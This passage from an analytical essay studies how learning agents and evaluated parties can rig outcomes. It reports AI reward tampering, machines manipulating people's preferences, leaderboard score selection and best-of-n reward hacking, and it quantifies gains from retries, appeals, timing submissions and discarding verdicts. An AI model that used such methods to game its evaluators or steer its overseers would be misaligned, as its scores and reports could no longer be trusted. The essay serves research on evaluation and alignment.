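The case of independent parents is unriggable only because the child must accept the first answer. Armstrong and colleagues do not work out what happens without that rule, but the calculation follows from their figures. Suppose the child may ask both parents and keep whichever answer it prefers. It ends up with the doctor goal only if both parents say "doctor", which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The chance of the banker goal rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the expected reward rises from 5.5 to

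*3/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 1 = 7.75*

The child has gained 2.25 only because it can discard an answer. The parents are no more lenient than before, and the child still cannot predict what either will say.

The martingale property fails after the first answer of "doctor". If the child stops there, it has no chance of the banker goal, but if it asks the other parent, the chance is 1/2. The expected goal now depends on the policy, so the process has become riggable. A second question raises the expected reward from 1 to 5.5, so the child would give up as much as 4.5 units of reward to ask it.

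The more often the parents agree, the less the child gains from being able to ask both. Suppose they agree with probability *p*, and each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". Both say "doctor" with probability *p*/2, so the option to ask both and choose is worth 4.5(1 − *p*). It is worth nothing if the parents always agree, 0.45 if they agree nine times in ten, and 2.25 if their answers are independent. Choosing a parent by coin toss needs the same rule, because a child who can ask for another toss after an unwelcome answer can also reach the other parent.

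### Influence that the definitions allow

A comment under *Learning and manipulating learning* objects that "uninfluenceability" is a misleading name. The commenter imagines a machine that is certain from the start that its goal is to make its human teacher smile as much as possible. The process is uninfluenceable because nothing the machine does can change this goal, but the machine still has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. The objection is right about the limits of the definition, which stops the machine from influencing which goal it learns but does not stop it from manipulating the people the goal concerns.

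The problem is harder when one person's preferences change over time. That person's earlier and later selves can disagree as two evaluators do, and a machine may be able to influence which self does the judging. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom a machine could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's present self would rate the first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but the converted Bob would rate each later one at +100. If Bob's current self at each step rates that step, the total rating for converting him is positive from the third step onward.

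If Bob's initial self judges everything, the assignment is fixed, and the machine no longer has that reason to convert him. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the machine arrives, its best policy is to keep him that way, and to convert him again if he recovers. Fixing the initial self can also give a machine a reason to change someone. In another of the paper's examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike being one. A machine that serves his initial self pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

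Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. The most protective rule allows a policy only if every self the person could become prefers it to the machine doing nothing. In Bob's case, this rules out every policy except doing nothing.

In another design, the agent treats what people say as evidence about a goal that already exists. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses this design alongside the counterfactual one. It calls a process "uninfluenceable" if its expected result is the same whatever the agent does, which Armstrong and colleagues call "unriggable". The paper shows that, under stated assumptions, the only reason an agent of either design has to affect the information it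 receives about its goal is to make it more informative. The agent therefore has no reason to steer the answer, but it might still interrogate someone by force to get a more informative one.

The assistance game puts the evidence approach into practice. A machine that does not know the goal tries to help a person who does, by watching what the person does. Armstrong's *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* responds to comments by Rohin Shah and Charlie Steiner. Shah argued that rigging requires one part of a system to estimate the goal by a fixed rule while another part, which knows more, exploits that rule. In an assistance game, a single agent does both jobs and the goal stays fixed, so the agent cannot expect to push its own beliefs towards an easy goal.

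Armstrong replied that preferences are not simply facts about the universe, so designers have to assume some link between what people do and what they want. A machine that starts at 50–50 between two goals and updates on whatever its programmer says can rig the result if it can influence what the programmer says, even though it may look like an ordinary learner. Armstrong later noted having misunderstood Shah, and the two positions are compatible. An agent cannot rig what it learns about a goal that is truly beyond its influence, but describing its learning as a prior and an update does not ensure that the goal is beyond its influence.

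Work on assistance games has since moved beyond toy examples. Earlier studies used about ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) used around 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. These advances make the approach more practical, but they do not settle whether the machine can steer a real person's behaviour, which it uses as evidence about its goal.

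*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) assumes that an agent can influence every feedback channel. Its method separates the action people evaluate from the action the agent takes, so that tampering with the feedback does not specifically favour the action that did the tampering. In experiments that included complex 3D environments, standard agents tampered with their feedback, while agents trained with this method performed well without tampering.

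In all these designs, commitment conflicts with correction. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process which people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable", so designers have to get a great deal right in advance. A committed agent may also ignore a correction it should heed. If the mother changes her mind after watching the child faint at the sight of blood, a child bound to what she would have said beforehand must still become a doctor.

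Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which people can still change the learning process, but the agent plans as if the current process will continue. Such an agent has no reason to resist or cause a change, because it ignores the effects of a change when it plans.

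## How retries, appeals, timing and discarding restore selection

The child who may ask both parents and keep the better answer gains 2.25 units of reward, even though the child can't predict either answer. Any agent that can draw again after an unwelcome verdict has the same advantage. The calculations below assume that the agent wants the highest verdict it can get and that the item stays the same between draws, so only leniency and noise can change.

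### Retrying until an item passes

An agent that needs a pass submits its item, stops if the item passes, and otherwise submits it again, up to *n* times. This breaks the condition that the verdict drawn is the one used, because a fail no longer counts once a pass follows it. If each try passes with probability *p*, independently of the others, the item fails every time with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Its chance of getting through is therefore

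*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If a bad item has a 10% chance of wrongly passing on each try, it has a 19% chance of passing within two tries, 41% within five and 65% within ten.

The formula depends heavily on the verdicts being independent. Suppose the error rate is 10% because one evaluator in a pool of ten always passes the item and the other nine never do. An agent that tries each evaluator in turn is then certain to get through by the tenth try. Or suppose the evaluators always agree, and all of them pass one bad item in ten. Retrying is then useless, because a bad item either passes the first time or never does. A 10% error rate on single verdicts can therefore mean a rate of 10%, 65% or 100% after ten tries, and distinguishing these cases requires repeated verdicts on the same items.

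### Retrying for a higher score

When the verdict is a score, the agent keeps the highest of its *n* draws. Suppose the possible verdicts on an item follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and measure them from their average in standard deviations. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them:

*max(y₁, y₂) = (y₁ + y₂)/2 + |y₁ − y₂|/2*

The first term has an expected value of zero. The difference between two independent draws is normal with a variance of 2, so its expected absolute value is 2/√π. Half of that is 1/√π, so an agent that can ask twice and keep the better verdict gains about 0.56 standard deviations on average.

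Michelen (2019), in *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls*, lists exact values for up to five draws and notes that no general formula seems to be known. Numerical tables can be used instead. The economist George Stigler (1961) printed one in *The Economics of Information* for a buyer who collects several price quotes and takes the lowest, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.

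| Draws | Expected best verdict, in standard deviations above average | Gain from the last draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.02 |

Stigler also collected real prices. In February 1959, Chicago car dealers quoted an average of $2,436 for identical Chevrolets, with a standard deviation of $42. If the quotes were roughly normally distributed, a buyer who asked five dealers instead of one would save about $49.

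The gain keeps growing with the number of draws, *n*, but very slowly. For large *n* it is close to √(2 ln *n*). *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random networks, uses the fact that this expression is also an upper limit on the average gain from normal draws, whether or not they are independent. An agent that wants to gain three standard deviations on average therefore needs at least 90 draws. Lowering a cap on retries from twenty to ten reduces the gain by only a third of a standard deviation, less than the agent gains from its first retry.

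### From a random draw to free choice

In a small pool, the agent can run out of evaluators. Take the standard five, with leniencies from −2 to 2, and ignore noise for the moment. If the agent draws *n* different evaluators, 5 − *n* remain undrawn. On average, these are spread equally over the *n* + 1 gaps below, between and above the drawn ones, so (5 − *n*)/(*n* + 1) of them are more lenient than the best evaluator drawn. The agent's expected leniency is therefore

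*2 − (5 − n)/(n + 1)*

This gives an advantage of 0, 1, 1.5, 1.8 and 2 for one to five draws. One draw is ordinary random assignment, and five draws amount to a free choice of evaluator. The second draw provides half the advantage of free choice, and the third brings it to three-quarters. If the same evaluator can be drawn more than once, the figures for two to five draws fall to 0.8, 1.2, 1.43 and 1.58.

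The gain can come even faster with a real pool of judges. *ShoppingComp* (2025), a test of AI systems as shopping assistants, had three models grade each system's product choices. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.25% when graded by a copy of itself, 41.12% with DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge and 54.19% with GPT-5. With one judge drawn at random, it would average 49.2%. If it could draw two different judges and keep the better score, it would average 53.5%, close to the 54.2% it would get by choosing its judge. Nearly all the gain comes from avoiding DeepSeek-V3.2's low score, which a second draw is enough to do.

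All three judges ranked Gemini first, GPT-5 second and DeepSeek third, so a lenient judge who graded all three models would not change the order. Choosing a lenient judge helps a company only if a stricter judge grades its rivals.

### Appealing the unwelcome verdicts

An agent with a right of appeal sees its first verdict and either accepts it or asks for a new one, which replaces the first even if it is worse. The appeal procedure may have been set long in advance, but the agent's choice after seeing the first verdict determines which evaluator's verdict counts. This violates the condition that the assignment must be settled before any verdict exists.

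An agent that appeals can expect an average replacement, so it should appeal whenever its first verdict is below average. If verdicts are normally distributed, this happens half the time, and the expected gain in those cases is zero. In the other half, the agent keeps a verdict that is on average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean. The overall expected gain is therefore 0.40 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for an agent that can keep the better of two verdicts. The gain is smaller because the agent can't return to its first verdict after appealing.

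If appeals in the standard pool go to a different evaluator from the first, an agent that draws the −2 evaluator appeals to one of the other four, whose average leniency is +0.5. An agent that draws the −1 evaluator also appeals, and the other four average +0.25. Agents that draw 0, +1 or +2 accept the first decision, so the expected leniency is (0.5 + 0.25 + 0 + 1 + 2)/5 = 0.75.

An agent with two appeals can expect a result 0.40 standard deviations above average if it rejects the first verdict, so it rejects any first verdict below that level. With the second appeal, its expected gain rises to 0.63 standard deviations. A pupil with two appeals will therefore challenge some marks that are already generous.

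Allowing appeals against fails also changes the mix of mistakes. Suppose evaluators fail 10% of good items and pass 10% of bad ones, and every failed item gets one appeal to an independent evaluator. A good item now fails only if both evaluators get it wrong, which happens 1% of the time, while a bad item passes 19% of the time. If good and bad items are equally common, the final verdict is wrong in 10% of cases, the same as without appeals. But there are fewer wrong fails and more wrong passes, which is worse when a wrong pass is the more dangerous mistake, as in a bridge inspection.

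### Waiting for a lenient evaluator

An agent that can see the rota can choose its evaluator without seeking a second verdict. It holds its item back until a lenient evaluator is on duty, then submits once. Even if the rota is drawn fairly and the first verdict stands, the agent can foresee who will judge its item and time its submission accordingly. Doctors do the same in a trial with badly concealed assignments when they turn away one patient and wait for the next.

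Suppose the rota lists the five evaluators once each, in random order, one per day. An agent that can read the whole list gets the +2 evaluator every time, after an average wait of two days. An agent that can see only *n* days ahead gets the most lenient of *n* different evaluators. The expected leniencies are the same as before, 1 for two days, 1.5 for three and so on.

Hiding the rota until the morning removes only a small part of the agent's advantage. Suppose chance picks an evaluator each day, possibly the same one twice, and the agent learns only today's name. It has five days before a deadline. On the last day it must take whoever is on duty, which is worth 0 on average. On the day before, it submits to an evaluator at +1 or +2 and otherwise waits, which is worth (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 2)/5 = 0.6. Working back to the first day gives 1.34, compared with 1.58 if the agent could read all five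 names in advance. To remove the advantage, the name has to stay hidden until the agent has submitted.

By timing its submission, an agent can exploit differences in leniency between evaluators but not noise in their verdicts, because it chooses before any verdict exists. If the evaluators are equally lenient but erratic, knowing the rota doesn't help the agent, and it would do better to retry. Timing is also the hardest of the four moves to detect. The records contain only one submission and one verdict, so counting submissions won't reveal it. An auditor would have to compare the submission dates with the rota.

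### Reporting only the best answer

An agent that discards verdicts asks *n* evaluators, looks at all the answers and reports one. As with retries, the draw alone no longer determines which verdict counts. The expected result is the same as for an agent that makes all *n* tries and keeps the best, so the table above applies. A retrying agent can save effort by stopping early, whereas this one has to make every draw. But it can collect its verdicts in parallel, and the reader sees what looks like a single ordinary verdict.

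*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by public votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. The paper points out that if the scores vary, the expected best of two or more is higher than the expected value of a single score.

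To isolate the effect, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. Publishing only the higher score would put the model 8.5 points above the average of the two. If the margins are the usual 95% intervals, each score has a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the expected advantage from picking the higher one is about 6 points. The observed gap is therefore well within what noise alone would produce.

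### The same evaluator or a new one

Asking a new evaluator redraws both leniency and noise, but asking the same evaluator again redraws only noise. If *s*² is the variance of leniency and σ² the variance of noise, the gain is the number in the table times √(*s*² + σ²) for new evaluators and times σ for the same one. This assumes that verdicts are normally distributed and the pool of evaluators is large. With the usual values of *s*² = 2 and σ² = 1, two draws gain 0.98 points from new evaluators and 0.56 from the same one, and ten draws gain 2.67 and 1.54.

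In the Brazilian essay data, lasting differences between models produced about four times as much variance as repeated markings by one model. An agent that keeps asking the same model would therefore gain about 44% as much as one that tries a new model each time.

Random assignment adds variance between evaluators, which doesn't help the agent on average as long as the first draw is binding. If the agent can retry, however, it can keep drawing evaluators until it gets a favorable one. Under fixed assignment, every retry goes to the same evaluator, so the agent can exploit only that evaluator's inconsistency. An institution that can't prevent retries therefore loses less by sending them all to the first evaluator than by drawing a new one each time.

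An evaluator's leniency also persists longer than noise. Stigler observed that if sellers' prices keep the same order from one period to the next, a buyer can search once and then return to the cheapest seller, but must search again each time if prices change at random. Between February and August 1959, the rank correlation of dealers' prices was zero for Ford and 0.33 for Chevrolet, so some of what a Chevrolet buyer learned in winter was still useful in summer.

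Similarly, an agent that has found the +2 evaluator can return with every later item, if the rules allow it, and gain two points each time from a single draw, whereas lucky noise in a score helps only one item. Agents can also share what they learn. Stigler notes that two buyers who compare prices have in effect canvassed twice as many sellers, apart from duplicates. Litigants with the same lawyer, or companies with the same consultant, could pool their knowledge of evaluators in the same way.

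### When draws resemble one another

Real evaluators often make similar mistakes. Let *r* be the correlation between any two draws. One can then write each draw as a part common to all of them plus a private part, as *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) does for normal variables:

*yᵢ = √r · z₀ + √(1 − r) · zᵢ*

Here *z*₀ and all the *zᵢ* are independent standard normal draws. Each *yᵢ* has a variance of *r* + (1 − *r*) = 1, and any two of them have a correlation of *r*. When the agent picks the highest *yᵢ*, the common part is the same whichever one it picks, so only the private parts matter:

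*max(yᵢ) = √r · z₀ + √(1 − r) · max(zᵢ)*

Because the expected value of *z*₀ is zero, correlation multiplies the gain by √(1 − *r*), which is 0.71 when *r* is 0.5 and 0.32 when *r* is 0.9. Ten draws with a correlation of 0.9 gain 0.49 standard deviations, less than two independent draws gain. At a correlation of 1, all the verdicts are identical, so extra draws gain nothing.

Asking one evaluator repeatedly is a special case. Before the evaluator is known, two of its verdicts have a correlation of *s*²/(*s*² + σ²), or 2/3 with the usual values, because they share its leniency. Multiplying the standard deviation √3 by √(1 − 2/3) gives 1, which equals σ, as expected.

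The factor is greater than 1 if the correlation is negative, which happens when an agent draws different evaluators from a small pool. The correlation is also negative in Michelen's proof about the fullest of several bins, because balls that land in one bin are missing from the others. The proof removes the common part in the same way.

The shared error *c* is common to every draw, so it drops out too:

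*max(v + c + bᵢ + eᵢ) = v + c + max(bᵢ + eᵢ)*

Asking again therefore leaves the shared error unchanged. The agent can benefit from that error only by changing the item, for example by lengthening an essay when every teacher rewards length.

When correlations are unequal, their average can understate the gain from resampling. Suppose an agent can consult 99 copies of one model and a single independent one. The average correlation between pairs is 0.98. Using that average gives an estimated gain of 0.35 standard deviations from 100 draws, but the agent has two independent opinions to choose from, so it gains 0.56. The smallest correlation gives a safe upper limit on the gain, because Slepian's lemma, in its general form, implies that draws which differ less from one another cannot have a higher expected maximum.

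*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) applies this reasoning to companies that privately test several related models and publish the best. In its illustrative scenarios, a lead obtained from 27 correlated tries needs the same statistical allowance as one from 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on how similar the models are.

They also found that it is easy to measure the wrong correlation when estimating the gain from picking the best variant. Five variants of one model tended to get the same questions right, with a typical correlation of 0.89 across all the questions in two tests, but the correlation between their overall scores was only 0.46. The overall score gave both tests equal weight, so the smaller one, with 1,319 maths problems, contributed about 91% of the chance variation, and the variants agreed much less on it. The first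 correlation implies a factor of 0.33 and the second 0.73, so using the correlation across questions would underestimate the gain by more than half.

### When every draw has a cost

So far the number of draws has been given, but an agent that pays for each one has to decide when to stop. Suppose verdicts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each draw costs *c*′ on the same scale, and the agent already has a verdict of *m*. Another draw beats *m* with probability 1 − *m*, and when it does, the average improvement is (1 − *m*)/2. The expected improvement is therefore (1 − *m*)²/2. The agent should draw again while this exceeds the cost, and stop once its verdict reaches

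*m = 1 − √(2c′)*

When each draw reduces the agent's payoff by 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. Each draw has a one-in-five chance of reaching it, so the agent makes five draws on average. The verdict it accepts is uniformly distributed between 0.8 and 1, so its mean is 0.9. After subtracting 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 for the draws, the agent's payoff is 0.8 on average, compared with 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48 from a single draw.

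The net result equals the threshold for a reason. An agent with a verdict exactly at the threshold is indifferent between stopping and continuing, so the threshold must equal the value of continuing. *Chapter 4. Applications. Markov Models*, from Thomas Ferguson's lecture notes on optimal stopping, derives the general rule for any distribution of independent verdicts *X*. The threshold *V* is the value for which

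*E[max(X − V, 0)] = c′*

The agent does better when it can look at each verdict before deciding whether to draw again. If it had to choose the number of draws, *n*, in advance, its expected best verdict would be *n*/(*n* + 1). Its best choice would be six draws, leaving it with an average of 0.857 − 0.12 = 0.737 instead of 0.8.

Ferguson's notes also prove that the same threshold is best whether or not the agent can go back to earlier verdicts. Since the threshold never moves, a verdict that was too low to accept once will always be too low. Making each new verdict replace the old one therefore does not reduce the agent's gain when it can appeal as often as it is willing to pay, but cuts the gain from 0.56 to 0.40 when only one appeal is available.

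Fees reduce shopping only gradually. At a fee of *c*′ per draw, the agent draws 1/√(2*c*′) times on average, so halving the number of draws requires quadrupling the fee. At a fee of 0.08, the agent draws 2.5 times on average and gets a mean verdict of 0.8. The fee must reach 0.5, half the scale, before the agent accepts any first verdict.

When the result is pass or fail, the agent should either never try or keep trying until it passes. A try that passes with probability *p* is worth making if *p* times the value of a pass exceeds the fee. A fail leaves the agent where it started, so if the first try was worth making, the next one is too. For the bad item with a 10% chance of passing, the agent has a reason to keep trying if the fee is below a tenth of the value of a pass.

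### Why disagreement makes shopping pay

The more evaluators disagree, the more an agent gains by shopping. A wider spread produces more very high and very low verdicts, but the agent keeps only the high ones. Suppose verdicts have the same average of 0.5 as before but range only from 0.25 to 0.75. At the same fee of 0.02, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.61, the average number of draws from 5 to 3.5, and the mean accepted verdict from 0.9 to 0.68. If all possible verdicts lay within 0.04 of one another, the agent would accept the first.

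When some evaluators are more predictable than others, disagreement also affects whom the agent asks first. Martin Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solves this problem for a searcher who can open several boxes, each with its own cost and distribution of rewards, and keep the best reward found. Each box has a threshold, calculated by the rule above as if no other box existed. The searcher opens the boxes in order of their thresholds, highest first, and stops when the best reward so far exceeds the thresholds of all the unopened boxes.

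Suppose a steady evaluator always gives 6 points, an erratic one gives 10 or 0 with equal probability, and each use of either deducts 1 point. If the first verdict were binding, the agent would choose the steady evaluator, who is more lenient on average. If the agent can try both and keep the better verdict, the thresholds are 6 − 1 = 5 for the steady evaluator and 8 for the erratic one, since 0.5 × (10 − 8) = 1. The agent therefore tries the erratic evaluator first and turns to the steady one only after a 0. This earns it an average of 6.5 points after deductions, compared with 6 if it starts with the steady evaluator. Letting agents shop for verdicts can thus send the most work to the least reliable evaluators.

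Weitzman also shows that the threshold does not depend on how bad the bad outcomes are. If the erratic evaluator gave −50 instead of 0, the agent would still go there first, because it would discard either score.

These thresholds assume that the agent knows the range of verdicts its item might get. An author who is unsure of a manuscript's quality learns from each rejection. Several low verdicts suggest a low true value, so the author can expect less from the next evaluator and has reason to accept a lower verdict. Weitzman lists this kind of learning among the things his model leaves out. An author who starts out too hopeful will try more evaluators than one who knows the manuscript's worth, and may then accept a verdict that would have seemed too low at the start.

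## What a selected verdict is worth: the optimizer's curse and Goodhart effects

The best of ten independent verdicts is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A verdict that high can come from a good item or a lucky error, and anyone relying on it needs to know which. If an agent submitted ten items and reports the highest-scoring one, both contribute, but if it submitted one item to ten evaluators, all of the gain comes from error.

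### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose a manager has an unbiased estimate of the value of each of several options and picks the option with the highest estimate. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler proved that the chosen option will still be worth less than its estimate on average. They named this the optimizer's curse.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Write *yₛ* and *vₛ* for the verdict and true value of the selected option, and *yₜ* and *vₜ* for those of the option that is truly best. Then

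*yₛ − vₛ ≥ yₜ − vₛ ≥ yₜ − vₜ*

The first step holds because no option has a higher verdict than the selected one, and the second because no option has a higher true value than the best one. The verdicts do not affect which option is best, so the error *yₜ − vₜ* has an expected value of zero. The error in the selected verdict is never smaller than *yₜ − vₜ*, so its average cannot be negative. As *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out, that average is zero only if the best option is certain to be selected.

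The curse is largest when the options are equally good. Their estimates then differ only because of errors, so the winner's estimate is too high by the same amount as the highest of repeated verdicts on one item. For three options and errors with a standard deviation of 1, that amount is 0.85 on average.

The curse is smaller when the options' true values differ more. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the manager picks the best option 73% of the time, and the estimate is 0.54 too high on average. If they are −3, 0 and 3, the manager picks the best option 98% of the time, and the estimate is 0.07 too high on average. These figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The original paper printed 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

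### Two ways to correct a selected verdict

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The manager treats each estimate as evidence and combines it with a prior, which describes how the true values of such options usually vary. When true values and errors both follow normal distributions, the corrected value is

*prior mean + (verdict − prior mean) × Var(v) / [Var(v) + Var(error)]*

If a school's essays deserve 12 on average, and their true values vary as much as the marking errors do, an essay marked 18 has a corrected value of 15. A manager who picks the essay with the highest corrected value is no longer disappointed on average. The corrected values are right on average given all the verdicts the manager has seen, and the choice depends only on those verdicts, so choosing adds no bias.

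This works only if the prior is right. Ben-Haim asks where these probabilities are supposed to come from, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* notes that people who know little tend to choose too wide a prior, so part of the optimizer's curse remains.

A second, independent verdict on the winner avoids the need for a prior. Its error played no part in the choice, so it is unbiased, unlike the first. But a verdict kept back for checking cannot help with choosing. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this separation to AI systems that developers tune on benchmark questions. The method repeatedly splits a fresh set of questions, using one part to weigh the candidates and the other to measure the result.

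### Choosing among items and choosing among evaluators

Suppose ten items have true values with a variance of 1, and each item's verdict includes an independent error, also with a variance of 1. The verdicts then have a variance of 2, and the highest of the ten is on average 1.54 × √2 = 2.18 above the mean. By the correction formula, half of that excess reflects true value, so the winning item is worth 1.09 more than an average one.

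If ten evaluators judge a single item of average quality, again with an error variance of 1, their highest verdict averages 1.54, but the item's quality has not changed.

| Selection | Average winning verdict | Average true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten items, one verdict each | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Best of ten verdicts on one average item | 1.54 | 0 | 1.54 |

A reader who sees only the winning verdict may not know which kind of selection produced it. If the reader mistakes the best of ten verdicts for a single verdict and halves it, as the formula suggests, they will still overrate an average item by 0.77.

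An agent can also take an intermediate approach and change the item slightly before each try. If ten versions of an essay differ in true value with a variance of only 0.25, the best verdict averages 1.72, of which 0.34 is true value. The more alike the versions are, the closer this comes to pure shopping for evaluators.

An agent choosing among items does better when the verdicts track quality more closely among those items. With perfect verdicts, the best of ten items would be worth 1.54. Choosing by the imperfect verdicts gained 1.09, or 71% of that. This share equals the correlation between verdict and true value, as it does for any number of items if everything is normally distributed.

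People who check an AI judge often calculate this correlation over the wrong set of items. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from Llama models, and had GPT-5 score every answer from 0 to 100. Reference scores released with the data served as the true values. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but picking the answer it scored highest captured only 21% of the gain that perfect selection would have achieved over a random pick. That answer was the best of the four 32% of the time.

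Most of the 0.47 came from differences between prompts. Some prompts got better answers from every model, and a judge can notice this without being able to tell which of the four answers is best. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, so under normal distributions the judge would capture 27% of the possible gain.

Ties probably account for some of the remaining shortfall. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt received the same score 67% of the time. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, Landesberg asked the judge to compare the two answers directly. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible best-of-two gain captured rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Some easy pairs with a deliberately bad answer raised these shares, but both methods used the same pairs.

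### When a higher score stops meaning a better item

Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In its regressional form, this happens because selecting high scores also selects high errors. In the example with equal variances, the correlation between scores and true values is 0.71 across all items, but only 0.38 among the top-scoring tenth and 0.30 among the top hundredth, so the score is a poorer guide to which of the selected items is best.

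Stricter selection still raises the average true value, however, from 1.24 in the top tenth to 1.88 in the top hundredth. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that with normal values and errors, the correlation falls towards zero as the selection threshold rises, while the expected true value grows without limit, a case they call "benign".

Their proof allows errors to depend on true value but assumes that true values vary more than errors do. Without this assumption, selection can do harm from the start. For each extra point of score, the expected true value changes by

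*[Var(v) + Cov(v, error)] / Var(y)*

This is negative if the errors favour bad items strongly enough. For example, an evaluator fooled by confident nonsense might give it higher marks than careful work.

The shape of the error distribution also matters. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider errors that are independent of true value but heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, the expected true value of the selected items falls back to the average of all items as the score required for selection rises. This happens because a very high score almost always comes from one extreme error, which carries no information about quality. They prove that if the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and true values have no upper limit, the expected true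 value of the selected items rises without limit.

A faulty marking program illustrates the heavy-tailed case. Suppose it works as in the earlier example, except that it returns an enormous random number for one essay in a thousand. In a batch of ten essays, the fault rarely matters, and the top-scoring essay is worth 1.08 on average. In a batch of 100, the average is 1.60. With 1,000 essays, there is a 63% chance that at least one score is one of these random numbers, and the average falls to 0.84. With 5,000, it falls to 0.02, so picking the top-scoring essay achieves almost nothing.

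The outcome can be worse than average if large errors tend to accompany low quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct such a case, in which the expected true value falls to its minimum as the selection threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal under some heavy-tailed errors.

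It is less clear how often real evaluators make such errors. A mark out of 20 can be wrong by at most 20, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure. They also examined two reward models, programs trained to predict human ratings. One gave 16,000 generated texts scores that were close to normally distributed. That suggests light-tailed errors, but the reassuring theorem also requires errors to be independent of quality, and in practice they probably are not.

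By then, researchers knew that optimizing too hard against a reward model could backfire. In 2023, Gao and colleagues had found that a language model's true performance declined if training moved it too far from its starting point. Later work has examined the same pattern in best-of-*n* selection, where a model writes *n* answers and a reward model picks one.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that as *n* grows, the expected true reward either moves in only one direction or reverses exactly once. If it rises and then falls, it cannot rise again. They call the turning point the hacking threshold.

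The threshold can come early. Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly, except that the top 5% of its scores go to worthless answers, and let the true reward of every other answer equal its rank on a scale from 0 to 1. The winner of *n* draws has rank *u* with probability density *nuⁿ⁻¹*, so its expected true reward is

*n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹*

The expected reward is 0.45 for a single answer and peaks at 0.62 for four. With 14 or more answers, selection does worse than taking the first answer, and with 50 the expected reward is 0.07. Meanwhile, the reward model's score for the selected answer keeps rising.

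Khalaf and colleagues ran a similar test with 60,000 answers to one prompt. They reversed the link between measured and true reward among the highest-scoring answers and left the rest correct. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, best-of-*n* did worse than a softer rule that sometimes picks a lower-scoring answer. With about 50 draws, the softer rule's picks had 10% higher true reward.

They then trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, whose scores counted as the true reward. In some runs, 25% of the training labels were wrong. The tests used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. In some tests, the true reward rose and then fell as *n* increased. Stopping at the peak avoided the loss, but finding the peak required a sample of true rewards, which an institution may not have. The larger model only approximates what people want, so these runs measure how far one model drifts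 from another.

### Learning from selected verdicts

A learner turns errors in verdicts into behaviour. Suppose a machine writes essays and is deciding how many Latin quotations to include. Each quotation is really worth *v*, and including *x* of them costs *x*²/2, because they get in the way of the argument. A machine that believes each is worth *r* will include *r* of them (treating the number as continuous, with negative values meaning fewer than usual), and its payoff is

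*vr − r²/2 = v²/2 − (r − v)²/2*

The machine loses half the square of its error compared with a machine given *v*. If it averages the answers of ten evaluators, each with an error variance of 1, it loses 0.05 on average. If it uses only one evaluator, it loses 0.5. If it learns from the highest of ten answers, it loses 1.36, much more than with a single evaluator. Errors from taking the highest answer also tend to have the same sign, so they don't cancel out over many decisions.

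The damage can accumulate when selection is repeated. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, analyse systems that propose changes to themselves, test them on a small set of questions and keep whatever scores better. Suppose each of four proposed changes would actually lower accuracy by 2 points, and measurement errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5 points. There is an 82% chance that at least one change appears to be an improvement. If the system tests on fresh questions each time, it loses 1.6 points per round on average, even though it recorded every change it kept as an improvement.

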